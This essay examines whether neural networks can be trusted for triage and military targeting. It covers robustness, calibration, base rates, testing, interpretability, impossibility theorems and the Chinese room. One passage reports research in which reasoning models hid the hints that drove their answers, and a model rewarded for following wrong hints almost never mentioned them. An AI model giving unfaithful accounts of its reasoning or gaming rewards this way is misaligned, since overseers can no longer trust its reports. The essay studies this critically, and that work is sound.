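Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to familiar pictures, but gives it no direct guidance about pictures unlike any in its training data. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore compared robust networks with people on strange pictures. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four highly robust classifiers labelled differently, usually with high confidence. For example, one network might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

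Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten viewers labelled the same way, the networks did no better than chance.

This result is weaker evidence against the networks than it sounds, because the average over the four networks had to be 50%. Whichever label a person chose, one of the two networks agreed and the other did not. The experiment did show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. For a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were no closer to people than the rest.

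Nobody can tailor pictures to one person's visual system in the same way, so people may have hidden weaknesses too. Still, the result supports the premise that networks are unreliable in unfamiliar cases, even networks trained specifically to resist deception. An army could not assume that a network that passes the standard robustness test would classify an unusual scene the way a soldier would.

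### When confidence misleads

A network that makes mistakes could still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to distrust, since a hospital could send the doubtful cases to a nurse. This depends on calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated triage network gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of needing intensive care, about 80 of them will need it. Calibration alone is not enough. If one patient in ten needs intensive care, a network that gives everyone a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the patients who need it.

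The usual training loss encourages calibration. Suppose a network gives 95% confidence to each of a group of answers, but only 80% of them are right. Its average loss on them is about 0.64, and lowering its confidence to 80% would cut that to 0.50. Gradient descent therefore tends to remove overconfidence, at least on cases like those in training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this argument for language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well, which need not favour accurate probabilities.

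Good calibration in training does not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example of soldiers and vehicles, a network that relied on the vehicle could give 95% confidence that a person beside one was a combatant, and be perfectly calibrated on its training images. In the town, only half of the people beside a vehicle might be combatants, but the network would still give 95%, because its confidence reflects the proportions in the training images. D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease networks had a similar problem with an unfamiliar camera.

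An unfamiliar input can even raise a network's confidence. Doubling every input to a weighted sum doubles the total. If a total of 3 gives 95% confidence, an input twice as extreme gives a total of 6 and 99.8% confidence, even if nothing like it appeared in training. Many classifiers must also divide 100% of their confidence among a fixed list of labels, with no option for "none of these". If the only labels are "combatant" and "civilian", the network must give a scarecrow one of them, possibly with high confidence.

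Language models can at least write "I don't know", but the usual tests reward guessing instead. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked a leading open model for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They compare such models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than leaving a blank, and a developer who trains a model to do well on tests scored this way is training it to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

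Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain 0.5. This argument about incentives does not establish how many confident errors the change would prevent. In triage, the penalty ought to depend on the harm, since sending a dying patient home is much worse than admitting a healthy one. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms in general benchmarks, but a hospital could do so for its own system.

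Better scoring would not catch every confident error, because some do not come from guessing. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of invented people, varying how strongly a surname predicted facts such as birthplace. They also trained the models to reply "I don't know" to questions about people whose biographies they had not seen. The more strongly surnames predicted the facts, the less often the models gave that reply, and larger models did no better. In a separate test, the researchers asked GPT-5 and other models real questions, repeating each one ten times and asking for the models' confidence. When the names in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the models reported higher confidence and answered more consistently, even when they were wrong. A hospital that asked a model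 the same question ten times and trusted a unanimous answer would miss these errors.

### Sixteen per cent

Suppose a weapon scans 10,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are combatants, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of each group, as its makers claimed. It flags 95 of the combatants as targets, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 civilians, which is 495 people. Civilians therefore make up 84% of the 590 people it flags.

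The result depends heavily on how common combatants are, which statisticians call the base rate.

| Combatants among 10,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are combatants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

A network trained on equal numbers of combatants and civilians would therefore label people as combatants with about 95% confidence when their actual chance of being combatants is 16%. Engineers could correct the figure with simple arithmetic if they knew the base rate, but in a real town nobody knows the base rate, and it may change overnight.

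For 90% of the people it flags to be combatants, while still finding 95 combatants, the classifier could flag only about 10 civilians. It would have to classify 99.9% of civilians correctly instead of 95%. The engineers could demand stronger evidence before the network flags anyone, but it would then miss more combatants.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If a person who also classifies 95% of each group correctly independently reviewed everyone the network flags, about 90 combatants and 25 civilians would remain flagged, so 78% of those still flagged would be combatants. But running the same network again on the same image adds nothing, and a reviewer who looks at the same blurred image, or who trusts the machine, will tend to repeat its mistakes.

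The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is right about 95% of each group and to a triage nurse looking for a rare disease, so it is not a reason to prefer people to machines. But a commander cannot tell from an accuracy figure alone how many of the people a weapon attacks will be civilians.

### 275 million miles

Driving ought to be the easiest setting in which to collect a track record. In 2013 American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are no deadlier than people, a tester needs so many miles without a death that cars exactly as deadly as people would have had at most a 5% chance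 of managing it:

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

The answer is about 275 million miles, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover.

That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that the cars would need about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, to estimate the death rate to within 20% rather than just show that it is below a limit. Strictly speaking, a developer who changes the software must also start again, because the old miles tested different software. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates.

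RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that the safety of driverless cars may be impossible to measure accurately until a great many are on the road, which would make other road users part of the test. Companies have since gathered crash records by running driverless cars on public roads.

War offers no comparable test, although the same formula would work. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon wrongly attacks someone in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 engagements in a row without a wrongful attack. They could stage that many on a range, but the calculation assumes the trials resemble later use. American roads next year will be much like this year's, whereas the next war may be fought in a city nobody has filmed, against an enemy who has studied the weapon and changed tactics.

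Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. A road death usually leaves a body, a wreck and a police report, but after a strike, the only evidence that the dead man was a combatant may be the classification that led to the attack. There is also no figure for soldiers comparable to the 1.09 deaths for drivers, so it is unclear what rate the weapon would have to beat. These difficulties are smaller for narrow tasks such as shooting down rockets, because testers can fire real rockets at the battery and easily see whether it hits them.

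### Looking inside

Examining how a network makes its decisions might be an alternative to such testing. Doctors could find the asthma rule in Caruana's logistic regression by reading one weight. The owner of a neural network can also read its weights, but there are billions of them, and a person can't find a rule to check in any single one. This is what people usually mean when they call networks opaque.

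Researchers have partial remedies, such as probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to detect, for instance, false answers. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found this activity carries information about whether an answer is right. But Wang and colleagues found that probes, like other methods of detecting false answers, became much less accurate as the link between surnames and facts grew stronger. When they tried these methods on two publicly available language models with real questions, most of the methods did barely better than chance where the association between question and answer was strongest.

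A likely reason is that a false answer based on a strong association looks much like a true one inside the network. A probe also learns from examples, so like the network, it can fail on unfamiliar cases. It may still catch errors that testers would otherwise miss, but somebody has to test the probe too, and testing it for war also requires realistic cases, which are hard to find.

Language models seem to offer an easier way, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Sometimes writing out the steps clearly helps the model reach the right answer. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word and checks each letter before answering, reliably counts correctly. If a model wrote out a drug calculation in this way, a pharmacist could check each step.

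A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint appeared, the hint had evidently influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it earned a reward for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. It learned to use the hint almost every time, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

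Those models date from early 2025, and later ones may be more or less faithful. The questions were also easy enough for a model to answer without written reasoning, which may reveal more when a task is too hard to do without it. Even so, a targeting system could explain its answer by writing that a man was carrying a rifle when the answer depended on the truck beside him. Testers could check by removing the truck from the image and seeing whether the answer changed, but they would first have to suspect that the truck mattered. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own decisions, so a soldier's explanation needs checking too.

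The written reasoning therefore gives an officer reviewing a proposed strike better grounds for stopping it than for proceeding. If the reasoning includes the truck but no weapon, the officer has found a fault that no accuracy figure would have revealed. The officer still has to check that a rifle is there even when the reasoning includes one.

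## Are any limits of machine learning proven?

The failures described so far were found by testing particular networks, and a better network might pass the same tests. A mathematical proof can cover every network of a given kind, including those nobody has built. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists about twenty kinds of such result, and some researchers have drawn conclusions from them about life-and-death decisions. But each theorem holds only under its assumptions, which may not fit a triage network or a drone. Some of the proofs would also apply to a human brain, so the limits they establish are no reason to prefer human judgement.

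### One layer and two

The oldest of these results is about the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron computes one weighted sum of its inputs and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that this simple form cannot compute some very simple functions. The best-known example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

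Suppose either of two drugs would save a patient, but he will die if he gets neither or both. Let *x*₁ be 1 if he gets the first drug and 0 if he does not, and let *x*₂ do the same for the second. A perceptron predicts survival if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*. To be right every time, it must meet four conditions:

- With neither drug, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* ≥ 0.
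- With only the first drug, the answer must be yes, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- With only the second, the answer must be yes, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- With both, the answer must be no, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

The two middle conditions together give *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

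A second layer removes the problem. One unit outputs 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 0.5, which means that the patient got at least one drug, and 0 otherwise. Another outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5, which means that he got both, and 0 otherwise. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first. The difference is 1 for exactly one drug and 0 otherwise, and the unit predicts survival if it is above 0.5.

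Rosenblatt's own machines already had a layer of fixed feature detectors before the weighted sum. *Rosenblatt's First Theorem and Frugality of Deep Learning* calls it a myth that Minsky and Papert exposed the limits of these machines, because Rosenblatt had proved that they could classify black-and-white images in any way, given enough detectors. Minsky and Papert's theorems assume limits on how much of the image each detector receives. The main drawback of a shallow network is its size. For one kind of maze puzzle, whose size is set by two numbers, *n* and *L*, the paper's shallow network needs about (*n*!)ᴸ units and its deep one about 2*Ln*². With *n* = 4 and *L* = 3, that is 13,824 units against 96.

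The XOR proof would apply to a brain cell that only compared a weighted sum with a threshold. But a brain has many cells connected in series, so the limit doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to a layered network. We can't conclude anything from the proof about machine judgement today, because the networks in dispute all have many layers. *Robust risk aggregation with neural networks* restates Kurt Hornik's theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any bounded continuous function as closely as we like. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not whether training will find it.

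### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when results are averaged over every possible set of right answers. Suppose three yes-or-no signs describe a patient, which makes eight kinds of patient, and a network has trained on six of them to make a yes-or-no judgement. There are four possible pairs of right answers for the other two kinds. Whatever the network predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one of these possibilities, about one kind in two of them, and about neither in the last, so its average accuracy is 50%. A method that deliberately predicted the opposite of what the training data suggest would also average 50%.

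The theorems count only errors on inputs outside the training data. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that otherwise a method's ability to reproduce its training data would confuse the comparison between methods.

The crucial assumption is that all four possibilities are equally likely. This gives as much weight to worlds where nearly identical patients have unrelated illnesses as to worlds like ours. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a good model exists for any particular computable function. A learning method can suit a problem because of its inductive bias, or built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small features everywhere in a picture, which seems to make natural images easier for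 them to learn.

The proof does not depend on how the learner works, so it also applies to a nurse. Averaged over all conceivable worlds, an experienced nurse would do no better with unfamiliar patients than someone tossing a coin. Nurses do better in practice because evolution and experience have given them biases that suit this world. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer people to machines. They do show that even a good learning method is unreliable in unfamiliar cases unless its biases suit those cases. The network that relied on army trucks, for example, had biases that suited its photographs but not the town.

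### Networks that no algorithm can find

A network that would do a job well may exist even though no procedure can produce it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, proved this for some methods of reconstructing an image from too few measurements, which is how fast MRI scans work. An earlier version of the paper, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, sets out the result in three parts. For a chosen number of digits of accuracy, there are families of problems for which:

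- networks with that accuracy exist, but no training algorithm can produce them for the whole family, and even one that makes random choices cannot guarantee better than a 50% chance of success;
- an algorithm can achieve one digit less, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need;
- an algorithm can achieve two digits less with very little data.

The difficulty arises because the algorithm never has exact data, only approximations that can be made as close as needed. Suppose it has to find two amounts *x* and *y*, neither of them negative, that satisfy *ax* + *y* = 1 and have the smallest possible total. If *a* is slightly above 1, the best answer is to make *x* about 1 and *y* zero. If *a* is slightly below 1, the best answer is to make *x* zero and *y* 1. The algorithm has to stop refining its approximation of *a* at some point and answer, and when *a* is extremely close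 to 1, the approximation could still be consistent with either case.

The theorem holds for any model of computation, so a faster computer would not help. It holds even for imaginary machines that can solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no real computer can do in general. It would also hold for a brain that had to produce such a network from the same inexact data.

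*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) reports a related result for classifiers. For many simple problems, accurate and stable networks exist, but training a network of fixed design produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable (adversarial examples can fool it). This supports the idea that adversarial examples arise partly from how engineers train networks. The result does not settle whether another way of building networks would avoid them.

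Colbrook and colleagues also identified conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable and accurate network. MRI typically meets these conditions. The networks they built this way withstood the attacks they tried. However, making a network stable can make it less accurate. A different network, trained on pictures of ellipses, was fairly stable, but it almost entirely erased a detail the researchers added that was unlike anything in its training data, and in a medical scan such a detail might be a tumour.

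Nobody has shown that triage or targeting is among the problems the theorem covers. But the theorem refutes the optimistic argument that because a good enough network must exist, enough training will find it.

### Must a language model state falsehoods?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can avoid stating falsehoods. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one right answer, and a computable function, the "ground truth", gives that answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. It starts with a list of models and a list of questions, then chooses the truth so that each model is wrong somewhere:

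| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

In the proof, the truth for question 1 is the opposite of the first model's answer, the truth for question 2 is the opposite of the second model's, and so on. The lists of models and questions can both be infinite, and each stage of a model's training can count as a separate model. If there are more possible answers than yes and no, the truth for each question can differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong infinitely often. The proof also works for a single model.

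It follows that no model can remove all its own errors by checking its work or writing out its reasoning. Combining several models does not remove them all either, because the combination is itself a model. A model can avoid an error by saying "I don't know", but if it answers even one question outside its training data, it will be wrong in some possible world.

The theorem does not establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as databases, programmed restrictions and human control. They say that errors in decisions about human life are very likely to be unacceptable. But the proof constructs a truth that a model gets wrong, which need not resemble anything a hospital would ask, and it gives no error rate. A model could be wrong about infinitely many questions and never mislead a nurse if all of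 those questions were longer than a million words. Suzuki and colleagues make a similar objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

The same table could include a row for a person. Anyone who gave a fixed answer to every question would be wrong in some possible world, so the theorem is no reason to have a doctor decide instead. Xu and colleagues also list tasks that take too long for present models, such as writing out every sequence of *n* As and Bs. With *n* = 50 there are more than 10¹⁵ sequences, too many for a person to write out either.

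The theorem does not cover a model that can consult a database or run a calculator, because such a model has information beyond its training examples. It also assumes a single right answer, but honest commanders may disagree about proportionality. The guessing that Kalai and colleagues traced to test scoring is a more practical concern, since developers can change the scoring.

### Learning to behave like a person

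*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a much larger claim. It describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI that behaves like a person and has ideal conditions for doing so. The engineer can collect any number of perfect examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it, and can use any learning method, present or future. A program that behaves suitably is known to exist.

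The standard for success is very low. If there are 100 possible actions and people might take any of 20 in a given situation, choosing at random would look human 20% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than that, and the method doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this is intractable, meaning the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the length of a situation's description. For example, if the time doubled with each extra binary digit, 100 extra digits would multiply it by about 10³⁰.

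Their proof is by contradiction:

1. Someone has samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is NP-hard, so it has no fast solution if, as most computer scientists believe, NP-hard problems have none.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it these samples as though they were situations and human actions, then test the resulting program on fresh samples.
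3. If the program beat chance, the first possibility would be true. If repeated attempts failed, the second almost certainly would be. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so a fast method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", however human it seems, and that rigorous tests would reveal this.

Guerzhoy's reply challenges the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but Hirahara's samples can come from almost any source, so the method could do well on people and fail on those samples without contradiction. Human behaviour is also highly structured; chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

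Guerzhoy also observes that the proof would still work if ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, replaced human behaviour. It would then "prove" that no network could learn to label those photographs, which networks did in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. A class of puzzles can be hard in general while a particular puzzle in it is easy, and nobody has shown whether human behaviour is one of the easy cases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, but repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of that behaviour, and the repaired proof would probably have to take inductive bias into account.

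This reply seems right, and the way children learn raises the same difficulty. They learn language and manners largely from examples, which they could not do if such learning were intractable for every method. Children may manage it because they inherit brains with suitable biases, but engineers might be able to give a network suitable biases too.

Even a sound version of the theorem would have limited consequences for triage, because a network can predict which patients need intensive care without behaving like a person in every situation. The theorem would matter more for judgements of proportionality, if weighing lives against military advantage requires the kind of open-ended reasoning that van Rooij and colleagues describe.

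### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, tried to prove a limit that applies to machines but not to people. They relied on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer could check. If such a system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite) and includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence of arithmetic that it cannot prove. Their argument runs as follows.

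1. Every machine corresponds to some formal system *F*, which can prove exactly what the machine can establish.
2. If *F* is consistent and includes arithmetic, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something the machine cannot. This holds for any machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The second premise is Gödel's theorem, which logicians accept. The first comes from Lucas. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes the passage in which he claims that embodying a formal system is essential to being a machine. A computer follows fixed rules, but the sentences it prints need not form a consistent system. A language model can output a claim in one conversation and its negation in the next, even when its processor does every multiplication correctly.

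The third premise is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* *F* is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. For ordinary systems of arithmetic, *F* can prove this conditional statement too. To go further than *F*, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. If *F* is supposed to describe the mathematician's own mind, the mathematician has to know that all of their own mathematical reasoning is consistent.

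Lucas tried to put this burden on his opponents. In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, he refused to take a proposed model of the mind seriously unless its proponent would vouch for its consistency. But a formal system for a whole mind would be enormous, and it could be consistent without anyone being able to tell. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), Gödel himself thought the mind might be equivalent to a finite machine that is "unable to understand completely its own functioning".

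People have also been wrongly confident that their axioms were consistent. Gottlob Frege believed his axioms provided a secure foundation for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to show that they led to a contradiction. Alan Turing replied to the argument from Gödel in 1950, before Lucas published his version. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine does. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing also suggested that the obvious way around Gödel's theorem was to give up consistency.

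Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that 2 and 2 make 5. This is true of standard formal logic, but Frege did not start believing that 2 and 2 make 5. People who discover a contradiction usually stop relying on some of their assumptions, and an engineer could design a machine to do the same.

As *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) explains, Penrose later concluded, more cautiously, that mathematicians do not discover truths by a procedure they could know to be sound, meaning one that proves only truths. They could still be using a procedure that is sound without anyone being able to know it, or one that is slightly unsound. Penrose gave further arguments against these possibilities, but *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians remain unconvinced,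 although they disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

The dispute continues. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency, if that means checking its actual derivations rather than proving Gödel's stronger sentence about consistency. If that is right, machines would not have the limitation that Lucas described. The objections to his third premise do not depend on this argument.

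Gödel's theorem would apply to a brain too, if its mathematical beliefs were consistent and a computer could in principle list them. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas could not assert it without contradicting himself, although everyone else can see that it is true. Even if Lucas were right, minds and machines would differ only in what they can prove in arithmetic, and a nurse choosing between two patients never needs to know whether a Gödel sentence is true. John Searle's Chinese room argument concerns a separate issue, whether a program can understand anything.

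### Limits that did not last

Engineers can't overturn a theorem and can only avoid it by changing one of its assumptions, as they did by adding a layer to the perceptron. A limit that has only been observed can disappear much faster. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, showed a limit of this kind. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games, but the best score by a leading AI model at launch was about 0.5%.

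In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This setup gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes as it plays. Astra scored 99.9% on another setup, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions using OpenAI's own features. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model scored on the standard setup. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, still an enormous improvement. The gap between Astra's two scores also shows that an apparent limit of a model can be partly due to the test conditions.

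ARC Prize had expected AI models to need more moves than people even when they solved a game. About 500 members of the public had played the games before the launch, and the foundation's human standard for each level was the median number of moves among those who completed it. In the setup with OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels.

These results are strong evidence against the general claim that neural networks cannot handle unfamiliar cases. But the games differ from life-and-death decisions in several ways, so anyone making the argument from learning has to specify which unfamiliar cases networks cannot handle.

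A player can explore and correct mistakes, but a weapon that fires at a surrendering soldier can't undo the shot. The benchmark also includes only games that people can solve, so a high score doesn't show how often a model would miss a signal that appears once in 1,000 encounters.

Every game has a definite goal, and the test can record whether the player reached it, but there is no such check for a judgement of proportionality. A model might become excellent at finding a game's goal without getting any better at cases where people disagree about what the goal should be.

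ARC Prize describes the games as deterministic, meaning the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. One maze game has guards and moving patrols, and when Astra could run its own code, it wrote a program to predict the patrols. An enemy who knew about the program would change the patrols, so the games do not test whether Astra could cope with an opponent that studied it and tried to deceive it.

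## Does a trained network understand what it is deciding about?

Suppose a man climbs out of a trench waving a white shirt. A drone films him, its network labels him "surrendering", and the drone does not fire. The label is correct, but the software may not understand what surrender is. A soldier who surrenders offers to stop fighting and trusts the other side to spare him, as the law requires it to. Several philosophers have argued that no computer could understand this, or that present ones do not. Some of their arguments imply that the drone will make mistakes, while others would apply even if it never made one.

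### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980) makes the best-known of these arguments. It argues against "strong AI", the view that computers with the right programs "can be literally said to understand" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). Searle had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers to simulate thought as meteorologists use them to simulate weather. His main example was a group of programs, developed by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story didn't mention this.

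Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a supply of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He identifies each symbol by its shape, follows the rules, and passes other symbols out. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of the symbols mean. He later set out the argument as premises:

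1. A program is formal, which means that it specifies operations on symbols by their shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something, such as a hamburger.
3. Operating on symbols by their shape is not enough, by itself, to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to have a mind.

Searle's Chinese room is meant to show that symbols don't get meaning from their shape alone. Searle considered the brain a machine, so he accepted that machines can think. He took it as a fact that brain processes produce intentionality, the property of being about something. He inferred that an artificial mind would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, which nobody could do just by writing a program.

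Searle meant his argument to cover "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena". A trained network running on a computer is a program in this sense, even though nobody wrote its rules. Someone with a list of the drone's weights could do its arithmetic by hand. If the network had ten billion weights and used each one once, he would need about 317 years to label a single image at one multiplication a second. The army would read the resulting number as "surrendering", but he would not know what it meant.

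The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the argument has drawn many critical replies. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

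This answer shows only that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and the critics never claimed that he did. If he had memorised a good enough rule book, his brain might support a second mind that understood Chinese without his knowing. That sounds far-fetched, but so does memorising the rule book. The systems reply doesn't prove that the whole system understands, either, so anyone who thinks it does needs some further reason.

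The robot reply is closer to the drone's case. According to this reply, a computer inside a robot could understand, because its symbols would be connected to things the robot saw and handled. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from a television camera and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he insisted that he would still understand nothing "except the rules for symbol manipulation". He added that the reply abandons strong AI, because on this view understanding needs causal connections to the world as well as a program. This is fair, but it is not an objection to the drone's makers, who never claimed that the program would understand surrender without a camera.

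In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined a man doing this with water pipes, opening and closing valves that stand for the connections between brain cells. He thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they copy the pattern of the signals but leave out whatever in brain cells produces understanding. Simulating a rainstorm likewise makes nobody wet, although simulating an addition does produce a real addition. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like rain or addition, and his example can't settle it, because people who think understanding is like addition will say that the pipes understand.

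On Searle's view, the drone's network does not understand surrender, and no trial could show that it does. But his argument gives the army no reason to expect mistakes, since the answers from the Chinese room were as good as a native speaker's.

### A dictionary without pictures

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's argument into a problem that engineers might solve, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string of symbols after another and find only more symbols. A program that defines "surrender" as "yield", and "yield" as "give up", is in the same position.

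Harnad proposed connecting some symbols directly to the things they stand for. A system would learn from its senses which features distinguish horses from everything else, and attach the word "horse" to whatever had them. He suggested neural networks could learn these features. Once the system had learned "horse" and "stripes" this way, it could learn from a definition that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it saw. Harnad was more hopeful than Searle because he counted the sensors as part of the system, so a man shuffling symbols inside a robot would not be doing everything the robot does.

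A language model trained only on text resembles the reader of the dictionary, except that people who had seen horses wrote the text, so its patterns reflect horses indirectly. Many current models also learn from images, and some robots learn from camera images paired with movements. This gives them the kind of connections Harnad wanted. But a label is connected only to the features the network uses. If the drone had learned to recognise the training ground where its images of surrender were staged, its "surrender" label would be connected to that location rather than to the act of surrendering.

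Surrender is also harder to ground than a horse. A camera can record raised hands and a dropped rifle, but not the man's intention to stop fighting, and what counts as a sign of that intention depends partly on convention. Harnad's method allows definitions, so a system could define surrender as a recognised signal plus an intention to stop fighting, but it would then need to ground "intention".

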